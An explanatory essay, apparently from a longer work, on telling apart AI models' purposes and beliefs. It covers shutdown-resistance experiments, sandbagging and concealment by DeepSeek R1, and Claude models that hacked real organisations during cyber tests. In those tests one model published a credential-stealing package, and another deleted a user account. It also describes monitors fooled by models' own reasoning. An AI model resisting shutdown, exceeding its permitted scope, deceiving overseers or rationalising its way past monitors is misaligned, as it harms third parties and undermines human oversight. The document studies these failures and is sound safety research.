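*Norms at a Price* raises a more basic objection to reading purposes from activations. Suppose researchers want a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input, to detect models that keep a rule only when watched. They need labelled examples to train and test it. If the labels come from observed behaviour, a model that always keeps the rule gets the same label as one that keeps it only when watched, because the two behave identically whenever anyone records what they do. A probe could match every label and still fail to tell them apart. The probe then has the same problem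 it was meant to solve, which is that many purposes fit the same behaviour. Using the probe in training makes this worse, because training then favours whatever the probe misses.

The obvious reply is to plant the purpose, so that the label comes from how researchers trained the model and not from its observed behavior. *Norms at a Price* accepts that this avoids the circularity, but says it requires a leap from planted deceivers to natural ones. Researchers designed the planted models to deceive in legible ways, whereas a natural deceiver would have survived training because nobody could detect its deception.

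AuditBench gives some idea of the size of that leap. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. If the method of planting makes that much difference, neither figure predicts the success rate for a purpose that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make their targets easier to audit than natural ones. The concealed purpose that Marks and colleagues planted gave auditors a further advantage, because the training documents named it. A purpose that developed during ordinary training might have no name for a verbaliser to repeat.

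Researchers know what they trained a model to do, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that they still have to work out what it believes and wants. It gives the example of a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the likelier explanation. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably responding to a trigger, not trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector that works on such models may therefore have learned to recognise triggers rather than deception.

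Explanations of behaviour that nobody planted can occasionally be checked too. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The natural language explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples confirmed the hypothesis independently of the explanations. However, they showed the origin of a mistaken belief about the user, and concealment learned in ordinary training might leave no such examples to find.

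## Shutdown resistance: self-preservation or unclear instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that works on catastrophic risks from AI, reported that language models solving maths problems sometimes disabled a script meant to shut them down. Nobody had planted a purpose in these models, so investigators had no training record to check an explanation against. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, but researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models had misjudged which of two instructions took priority, and tested this by changing the instructions.

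### The experiment

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises Palisade's results. Thirteen models each worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs when they had no instruction about it. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when it was told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the current task. Its rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

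The high rates of resistance without an instruction to allow shutdown are weak evidence of a wish to survive. The user had asked for answers, and as Thorstad notes, the models had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt that task. Grok 4's 72% rate is harder to explain this way, because in those runs the user had told it to allow shutdown.

### Changing the instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025). They counted the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately after the warning, a stricter measure than Palisade's. It complied in 7% of 1,000 runs with no instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the user had told it in advance to allow shutdown. In some of the remaining runs, the model did not sabotage the shutdown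 but only tried to hand in its answers early or save its work.

They then read what Gemini wrote straight after the warning. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. This suggested that it took finishing the problems to be the instruction with priority. To test this, they made three changes:

- **Priority.** The user's message said that allowing shutdown took precedence over all other instructions, and that the model should keep requesting problems.
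- **Replacement.** The message also said that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one.
- **Shutdown after the task.** The original instructions stayed, but the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers.

The explanations predict the following behaviour:

| Explanation | Priority | Replacement | Shutdown after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival matters more to the model than obedience | Resists | Resists | Resists |
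| Survival matters, but less than obedience | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| The model takes finishing the problems to be the main instruction | Complies | Complies | Complies |

Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs of each version, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for each of the others. The results are strong evidence against survival as an overriding purpose, at least in this setting. Google DeepMind acknowledges that they don't rule out a weaker preference for survival. To look for one, an investigator could let the model choose whether to stay on after finishing its work, with no instruction either way.

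Like the causal test of intention, the third change guarantees an outcome, in this case the finished answers. Once the answers were in, the models no longer had unfinished work as a reason to resist shutdown, and they stopped resisting.

The first change is harder to interpret because it both settled which instruction had priority and told the model how to comply. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes issued no command at all, apparently believing that this was how to accept shutdown. Their measure counted these runs as failures even though the model was trying to obey. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from telling the model how to comply.

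Many models may also have misread their circumstances. Without an advance instruction, Gemini wondered in 33% of non-compliant runs whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the instruction, far fewer runs were non-compliant, but Gemini wondered this in 89% of them. One reader compared the models to someone taking a maths quiz who agrees to give up their pen if asked, then hides it. The researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because players who hear a voice announce that taking the key will end the game early may assume that getting round the rule is the puzzle. A model that makes a similar assumption may be trying to do what the user wants when it disables the script.

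### Palisade's reply and later tests

Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but some resistance remained in its tests. Google DeepMind ran Palisade's prompts in its own version of the experiment and found them less effective than its own wording. However, Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, the model with most of the remaining resistance. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but neither shows how Grok 4 would respond to Google DeepMind's wording, which worked on the other models.

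Palisade's researchers say they never claimed that the models have a general survival motive, and they agree that something like a drive to complete the task explains much of the behaviour. They also point out that there are so many possible prompts that someone can always find one that removes a given behaviour, so it matters how hard an investigator searched. This is a fair objection to a single successful edit, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda partly answered it by giving o3 and o4-mini the clarified instructions they had developed on Gemini.

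A participant in a one-week research project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated the comparison on o4-mini. With Palisade's instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With Google DeepMind's wording it never resisted, though after only 100 runs the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported shutdown resistance in a robot controlled by a language model. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. No one seems to have published a repeat of the Google DeepMind comparison on models released in 2026, and the results for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro may not apply to them.

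### Survival as a means

Some readers of the Google DeepMind analysis thought it explained away the behaviour that worried them. An agent can't finish a task once someone has shut it down, so almost any purpose gives it a reason to keep running. Safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, because agents with very different purposes have reason to seek the same means. On this view, disabling the script to finish some maths problems is an early case of that behaviour, and an instruction that stops it here won't stop the same reasoning elsewhere.

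One of the researchers replied that a model that adopts the purpose a user gives it differs from one that keeps its own purpose across tasks. If instructions can set a model's purpose, they can also set limits that override it. A model with its own lasting purpose might ignore those limits.

Both sides can agree that a model that disables the script to finish its problems intends to avoid shutdown as a means to finishing them. A model breaks the rule "allow shutdown when told to" whether it avoids shutdown as a means or as an end, so a compliance check can find a breach from the actions alone. The purpose still matters when choosing a safeguard, since clearer instructions may not restrain a model that avoids shutdown as an end in itself.

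Thorstad adds that an agent may have several purposes. Staying on might help it finish a task but conflict with respecting what people want, so it won't necessarily resist shutdown just because survival is useful for one purpose. He also notes that Palisade studied a single task in which continuing did no significant harm. We can infer little about what a model would do if continuing were catastrophic from how it weighs an unfinished list of sums against a shutdown request.

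### Finding an edit that separates the explanations

*Why Did My Model Do That?*, the study by Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues that includes Kimi K2.5's funding email, describes the general method. Researchers find a change to the environment for which two competing explanations predict different behaviour, then run the model again with that change.

In one of their experiments, the model DeepSeek R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself said it had made an evaluation too easy because the evaluation served the development of autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. It might have shared the objection to weapons or wanted to be consistent with its earlier self. To separate these motives, the researchers changed the note to attribute the tampering to an employee. R1 could still object to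 weapons, but it had no earlier conduct of its own to be consistent with. Concealment fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in other models.

A third possibility was that R1 trusted its own notes more than an employee's. But it expressed doubt about the employee's note in 16.6% of runs and about its own in 12.2%, a difference too small to explain the drop. Singh and colleagues tentatively conclude that consistency was the main motive.

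A badly chosen edit can make self-preservation look more likely than it is. In another test, R1 read that it would undergo "unlearning" instead of deployment if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, and it kept its score down in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it often thought the user *wanted* a low score. The researchers added a sentence saying they wanted to measure its maximum ability accurately, but R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In many of these, it acknowledged the sentence but treated the threat of unlearning as more important. More thorough changes reduced the rate to 4.2%.

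An investigator who had tried only the added sentence might have taken the remaining 34.9% as evidence of self-preservation. Grok 4's 67% calls for the same caution, since a model can fail to respond to a clarification without defying it. But the more thorough changes also made the document longer and marked the threat as a note for developers or as deleted text, so R1 may have given the threat less weight. If so, the changes would have weakened any survival motive as well as the confusion.

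An edit can even introduce a new motive. Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by looking the number up. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious assessment, cheating fell to 56.5%. But the model also wrote more often that there must be a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The drop may therefore understate how much the pressure of an assessment had contributed to the cheating.

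### From a name to a state

"Self-preservation" can describe a model's behavior or the purpose behind it. A study that establishes the behavior can easily seem to have established the purpose too. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", a model's covert pursuit of its own ends, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to show that apes could learn language. They argue that studies of scheming often lack hypotheses and control conditions, and that the subject invites motivated reasoning by researchers. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. Gupta and colleagues make a related criticism about vague concepts and limited causal tests.

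Newer terms raise the same problem. Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers called this "peer preservation" and suggested that it might reflect an aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The models may also have been reproducing patterns from human writing about protecting others. A useful control would be to ask the same models to switch off an ordinary database that somebody relied on. If they protected the database just as often, a general reluctance to switch things off would explain both results without solidarity.

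Another response is to define the behaviour without referring to a mental state. Taraz and colleagues label an agent deceptive if it systematically tries to make another agent believe something false. They leave out intention because written reasoning is an unreliable guide to it. This makes the labels easier to check, since a reader can compare an agent's claims with the messages and calendar it has seen. The definition still involves purpose, because "systematically" here means that the agent acts towards some end and not at random. It also isn't enough to show that an agent broke a norm such as "never knowingly mislead a colleague", which requires the agent to have known that the claim was false.

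### When beliefs and purposes are both unknown

An investigator who knows either what an agent believes or what it wants can often work out the other. With a language model, both may be unknown. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that identifying strategic deception requires claims about both, and that for current models the evidence may, in the worst case, fit several answers equally well.

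In the shutdown experiment, a model that disables the script might want to survive and believe the threat, or it might want to please the user and believe that the shutdown is part of a puzzle. Compliance is just as ambiguous. A model that wanted above all to survive could still request the next problem if it believed that nobody would wipe it. Google DeepMind thinks it quite plausible that the models recognised the experiment as a contrived test. Perfect compliance under the threat of replacement is therefore evidence against a survival motive only to the extent that the models believed the threat.

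Training can produce the same ambiguity. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a model trained to summarise loan applications and rewarded for favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. The summaries alone don't establish whether the model planned to conceal the bias or acquired a habit of criticising those applicants without representing the monitor at all.

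A model's written reasoning can help, but it may not reveal one settled belief. OpenAI found that late in one model's training, some of its reasoning about the test it might be in became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

An investigator can change what the agent believes while keeping its likely purpose fixed, then do the reverse. A poker player who bluffs to make an opponent fold will stop after learning that this opponent never folds, while a player who bets out of habit will carry on. Similarly, an investigator could tell the loan model that the monitor had been switched off. If the model believed this and had been deliberately evading the monitor, it would have less reason to avoid mentioning nationality. If it had only a habit, its summaries should stay much the same. Such experiments can't prove a belief and a purpose independently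 of each other, but each one adds a result that a wrong pair would have to fit.

### Predicting the rest of a run

Psychological terms can still be useful if they help predict what an agent does next, which is also the standard in Dennett's intentional stance. In the number-guessing task, for example, Kimi K2 Thinking often wrote about whether to cheat before taking any action. Whether it considered cheating predicted whether it later cheated, with an F1 score of 0.92. This score combines the share of predicted cheats that happened with the share of actual cheats that were predicted, and 1 is perfect.

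A passage of text predicted the cheating, and one can use it as a warning without calling it a purpose. Singh and colleagues also found that runs were more likely to end in cheating when the model's first ten paragraphs focused more on the set-up than on the maths. An inferred purpose therefore has to do more than predict cheating as well as such cues do. It should also predict behaviour in situations that differ from the one that suggested it.

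Kimi K2.5's funding email is a test of this kind. "Ethical concern about surveillance" was a good description of why the model disclosed the company's main client to investors. If that were the whole purpose, the model should have disclosed the client about as often to other recipients. Instead, the disclosure rate ranged from 88% for the company's board to 11% for landlords. It was only 29% for a reporter and 23% for a regulator, although either might have acted against the surveillance. "Protecting recipients who could lose money by acting on incomplete information" fits these results better. This explanation can also be tested, because it predicts that the rate should fall if the same investors have already read the legal review.

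## Claude Mythos 5 on the real internet: what the model took its circumstances to be

In 2026, four Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills, although their instructions said they had no internet access. Their purpose was fairly clear, because they never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercise. Their beliefs about their circumstances were much less clear. They might have believed that the systems were simulated, or that they had permission to attack them.

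The exercises were *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a player breaks into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside partner had built them, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July. Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it published a longer assessment that added the fourth incident and withdrew this claim as too strong, because it had rested "solely on what Claude said it believed". For the new assessment, researchers also questioned the models partway through the transcripts, ran them again with edited evidence, and examined their activations.

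### The malicious package

Claude Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. The company's network was simulated, but the model soon found credentials that let it reach the real internet. It also read that one of the company's users periodically installed a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI, the public index from which most Python software is installed. It decided to register the name and upload code that would steal credentials from any machine that installed the package. Anthropic considers it plausible that the exercise's designers intended this solution, but isn't sure.

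The model needed an email address to register on PyPI, and it looked for a phone number so that it could get one. It searched for cryptocurrency to pay for the number and tried to use credentials for online payment processors. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published three versions of the package, which 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic believes these machines all belonged to security firms that inspect new packages. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, and the model used them to get into the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

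In its written reasoning, the model generally called all of this a simulation. At action 81 of 1,881, it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and not okay, but said it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When the security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

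At least three maxims fit this behaviour. In each, the act is to publish the package and the purpose is to get the flag. They differ in the circumstances the model takes to hold:

- **Mistake.** C: the internet it can reach is simulated.
- **Indifference.** C: the internet it can reach may be simulated or real.
- **Pretence.** C: the internet it can reach is real, whatever the written reasoning says.

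### The same evidence out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet, the researchers showed separate instances of it each tool result on its own, without the preceding context. These instances judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address whether they were real in 27%.

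Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence but that the context biased its interpretation. Part of the difference between its interpretation and that of the separate instances could be reasonable, however. The prompt had told the original model it had no internet access, while the separate instances saw only the result. A good simulation is designed to look real, so anyone who expects one learns little from a realistic web page. The separate instances were also asked the question directly, whereas the original model could pass over it.

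This defence gets weaker as the run goes on. The designers would have had to imitate email providers, payment processors and several security firms for a single exercise. Anthropic adds that steps such as searching for cryptocurrency are unlikely to be part of a capture-the-flag task. Mythos 5 also never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

Dennett argues that a false belief needs a special history, and this one has a plausible history. Besides what the prompt said, the model started in a simulated network, and many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated too. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that a website or application was not real. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in a *sandbox*, an isolated test environment. In those episodes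 it was right about its circumstances. Such training could have led the model to believe sincerely that unfamiliar systems are simulated, or could just as easily have taught it to write that they are whenever a rule prohibited what it was trying to do.

### Which changes stopped it

If Mythos 5 acted only because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. The researchers tested this by resampling the run from action 58, when the model was exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to uploading the package. They edited the tool results to look more real or more fake, for example by adding certificate information.

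When the model saw signs of reality at action 67, it wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs. At action 58, it did so in 74 to 89% of runs, whichever evidence it saw. In one run, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

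These results count against a simple mistake, but they don't prove that the model thought the internet was real. A model that wrote "might be real" could have put the probability at only 10% and carried on because it was willing to take that risk. The researchers also found five places in the original run where the model responded to signs that the environment was real by noting that its next step would work either way. None of these came while it was considering a harmful action, so they are only weak evidence that it didn't care whether the environment was real.

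A blunter edit, which added a line to the preceding tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and not emulated, had a different effect. The model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This is hard to square with complete indifference, since an indifferent model would have ignored the line. Pretence also fits less well, because a model that already knew it was on the real internet would have learned nothing new, though it could still have stopped because it no longer had a credible excuse. Both experiments best fit a model that took its circumstances to be something like "nothing has yet proved that this is real".

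In a third experiment, the researchers inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The results depended on how recent the message was:

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The message contained no information about whether the internet was real, and its meaning didn't change as it moved further back in the transcript. None of the three maxims predicts the decline. Anthropic calls it a momentum effect, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction it would otherwise follow. Alternatively, the later turns may have made the reminder look less important, because they showed the model carrying on without anyone objecting.

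All these runs began after the model had left the sandbox, so they can't show how often it would have left from a fresh start. In some of the misbehaviour, the model may simply have been continuing what was already in the transcript. Anthropic also warns that the edits and the tool results, which another Claude model simulated in the longer runs, don't perfectly reproduce the original environment.

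### Asking the model

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers in which it acknowledged this peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to uploading the package. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. It rose to 30–40% near the end, after a *compaction*, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long transcript with a summary.

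Anthropic thinks the early peak suggests that the model knowingly took actions that might be harmful, but one series of answers is weak evidence for this. In the resampling experiment, the researchers asked a similar question just before the model committed to its plan, and only 10% of answers in unedited runs acknowledged a possible impact. Adding signs that the environment was real raised this to 17%, though the margins of error were wide and overlapped. Anthropic says that the wording of a question affected the answers, which may explain part of the difference from the early peak.

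Acknowledgements of possible harm also rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. This suggests that the model held back its concerns from operators, though an invitation to write privately might encourage any model to voice more doubts. The model acknowledged harm in 13% of answers just after dangerous actions and in 17% after other actions, but this smaller comparison is harder to interpret.

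The clearest problem was that the model's answers were inconsistent. When Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or reduce what it was doing. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2%. It had no new evidence, but admitting doubt now meant having to justify carrying on. Anthropic concludes that at least one of the contradictory answers can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The model may also have had no stable estimate and produced a new one to fit each question.

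### Signs of doubt in the activations

If Mythos 5 privately doubted that it was in a simulation, its activations might contain evidence of that doubt. The researchers used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into short English explanations, and the *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

The lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. The autoencoder's explanations described something as real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its environment simulated. In both analyses, the researchers checked that the model had not written the doubt in the surrounding text.

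However, "real" is ambiguous. One explanation described a "real Stripe Checkout page" as having loaded, at a point where the reasoning referred to the page as simulated. "Real" could mean that the page was on the real internet, or only that it was a working payment page and not an error message. Comparing these runs with runs in an actual simulation would help show how often the tool labels things real when they are not.

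The researchers found signs of rationalisation in 4% of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. Some explanations described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic concedes that this phrase may only describe the text, because the model was arguing that it could continue. It considers the activation results inconclusive on their own and trusts them less than the written reasoning and the answers to questions. That ranking reflects how much experience researchers have with interpreting each method's results, but it gives most weight to the two methods that depend on the model's account of itself.

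### Recklessness without a settled belief

Anthropic describes two failings. *Biased reasoning* is interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions. *Recklessness* is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. The researchers do not need to establish exactly what the model believed to identify either failing.

The second term is broader than recklessness in criminal law. Under the Model Penal Code, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. There is fairly good evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of the risk. At action 82 it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would not be okay, and it had just noticed signs that this PyPI was real. A check of "never knowingly attack a real organisation" should return no verdict, because the experiments don't establish that the model knew. A check of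 "never attack a system that you have good reason to think might be real" should find a breach if the model didn't care whether the system was real, pretended to believe it wasn't, or mistakenly believed it wasn't despite having good reason to doubt that.

### A model that stopped, usually by luck

The second model was an unreleased research model that Anthropic thinks is about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the model had found the flag. While looking for the machine, the model reached the real internet and spent a long time testing whether it was real. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet and that neighbouring machines belonged to other players' exercises. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped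 the attack.

This model tested whether it was in a simulation, but its reading of the results was biased too. Separate instances judged that 66% of the evidence from its tests pointed to the real internet. In the original run, the model read 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Some of the evidence did point to a simulation, such as replies that seemed to arrive too fast. When the researchers replayed the tests, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

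When the researchers reran the model from the moment it decided to stop, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so its original decision is weak evidence that it would not knowingly attack a real company. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But if a run that continued once was likely to continue again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

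The small chance of stopping did depend on what the model believed about its circumstances. It fell to zero when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. When they started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model stopped every time, and when the statement said the internet was simulated, it never stopped. With a neutral opening, it stopped 14% of the time. The main difficulty was therefore getting the model to conclude that the company was real, since it acted on that conclusion once it reached it.

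Having no way to quit seems to have helped push the model towards the wrong conclusion. When the researchers added a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every run within four turns of losing its target. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. The model also admitted its bias more readily than Mythos 5. It conceded at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it went on to conclude that the environment was real after all. The question had already listed the ways the model's reasoning was one-sided, so the prompting may partly explain these admissions.

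### Right about the company, wrong about permission

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After failing to find its flag on the intended target, it searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it described the site as real and its 433 users as real people. This company was attacked in four runs of the same exercise.

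When asked, Opus 4.7 said that the company was real in 89% of answers and that it had permission to access the system in 75%. It usually supposed that the organisers had made an arrangement with the company. The model had therefore correctly identified one of its circumstances and apparently misjudged another, so the researchers tested the two separately:

| Added to the transcript | Runs that read data or did anything more serious |
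|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A banner on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the user forbidding access | 0% |

Most of the remaining activity under the banner was reading. The model tried to change data, scan the system or bypass its login in only about 2% of runs. The model's behaviour is better evidence than its answers that it was relying on supposed permission, because the behaviour changed when the permission was in doubt but not when the company looked more real.

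The mistake was still careless. Opus 4.7 raised the question of ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had given it permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had none. This was a leading question, so the model may not have known the answer earlier, but it could have worked it out by asking itself the same thing.

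The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to do so failed because of another configuration error, and the model tried to give up seven more times. It then attacked a third party's machine, which it said was part of the exercise. It never called the environment simulated or questioned its authority, but in about 1% of its reasoning passages it considered that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic has studied this case less than the others, and the account of the model's beliefs rests mostly on what the model said.

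### The verdicts

For all four models, the doubtful part of the maxim is C, the circumstances the model took to hold. The purpose in every incident was the same permitted one, to get the flag. None of the incidents would therefore have breached a purpose restriction such as "attack systems only to solve the exercise". Rules about the circumstances give more useful results.

| Model | Doubtful circumstance | "Never access a third party's system without permission" | "Never knowingly attack a real organisation" | "Never knowingly exceed your permission" |
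|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Whether the internet was real | Breach | No verdict | No verdict |
| Internal research model | Whether the neighbouring machines were real | Breach | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| Opus 4.7 | Whether the exercise covered a real company | Breach | Breach | Probably no breach |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Whether the machine belonged to the exercise | Breach | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |

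The "probably" entries depend on treating a poorly supported belief as a genuine one. An operator who did not want to rely on that assumption could require agents to check who owns a system before attacking it. An auditor could then look for the check in the transcript without deciding what the model believed.

### Monitors and the model's excuses

Anthropic tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One of them checks transcripts after the fact for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and the activity permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

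Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. With the internal research model, the monitor caught the attack only because the model noticed the harm it was causing and described it in its reasoning. The user's messages, the tool calls and their results did not trigger the monitor. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This would take more compute and produce more false alarms, but a model's excuse could no longer cancel out evidence from its actions.

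The checker in Claude Code's auto mode, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because they looked like an ordinary exercise, which the checker's instructions told it to allow. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried a simple variation and was denied again.

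Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests would have blocked all three incidents. They would have done so almost immediately, because the prompts described a hacking exercise, and they also flagged many actions the models took before reaching the internet. For these reasons, nobody runs the filters during such tests, and the fact that they would have blocked the incidents is little evidence that they can distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

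### A second incident with the same model

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of AISI's tests. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

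Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by editing the summary produced by compaction. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tool results, or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test. When asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not, after about four edits, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when left to continue, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

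The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a single unambiguous line stopped the upload to PyPI. The difference may be due to where the text appeared. Anthropic's line was at the start of the latest tool result, while AISI's edits were in a long summary alongside the model's plan of attack and its earlier claims that the maintainer was a planted persona. The scope reminders had also become much less effective within a few turns. If this explanation is right, a model's answers when questioned are a poor guide to its actions, because the question draws its attention to facts it would otherwise overlook.

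Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at the quality of the model's arguments. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project. A human programmer who used Claude would have the same file, so it doesn't favour either explanation. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would go both ways, so this is good evidence of bias, although it doesn't establish that the model was aware of it.

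Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of seven models, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The finding depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three Claude models. Each model had explicitly considered harm to real people in between 11% and 57% of the runs where it attacked. In many of the other attacks, the model may never have formed a belief about whether its target was real, in which case an investigator would have no belief to find.

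### Testing newer models in simulations

Anthropic built a simulated version of the capture-the-flag problem, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so at rates of 31% and 33%, and only when they had written that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. An investigator therefore can't tell from these runs whether the newer models would also have taken the real internet for a simulation.

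Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating such misbehaviour as important evidence, since models have also claimed to be in a simulation when they were not. This is sensible for deciding on safeguards but less helpful for inferring a maxim, because a model that attacks only in what it correctly takes to be a simulation may be complying with the norm. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to be informative.

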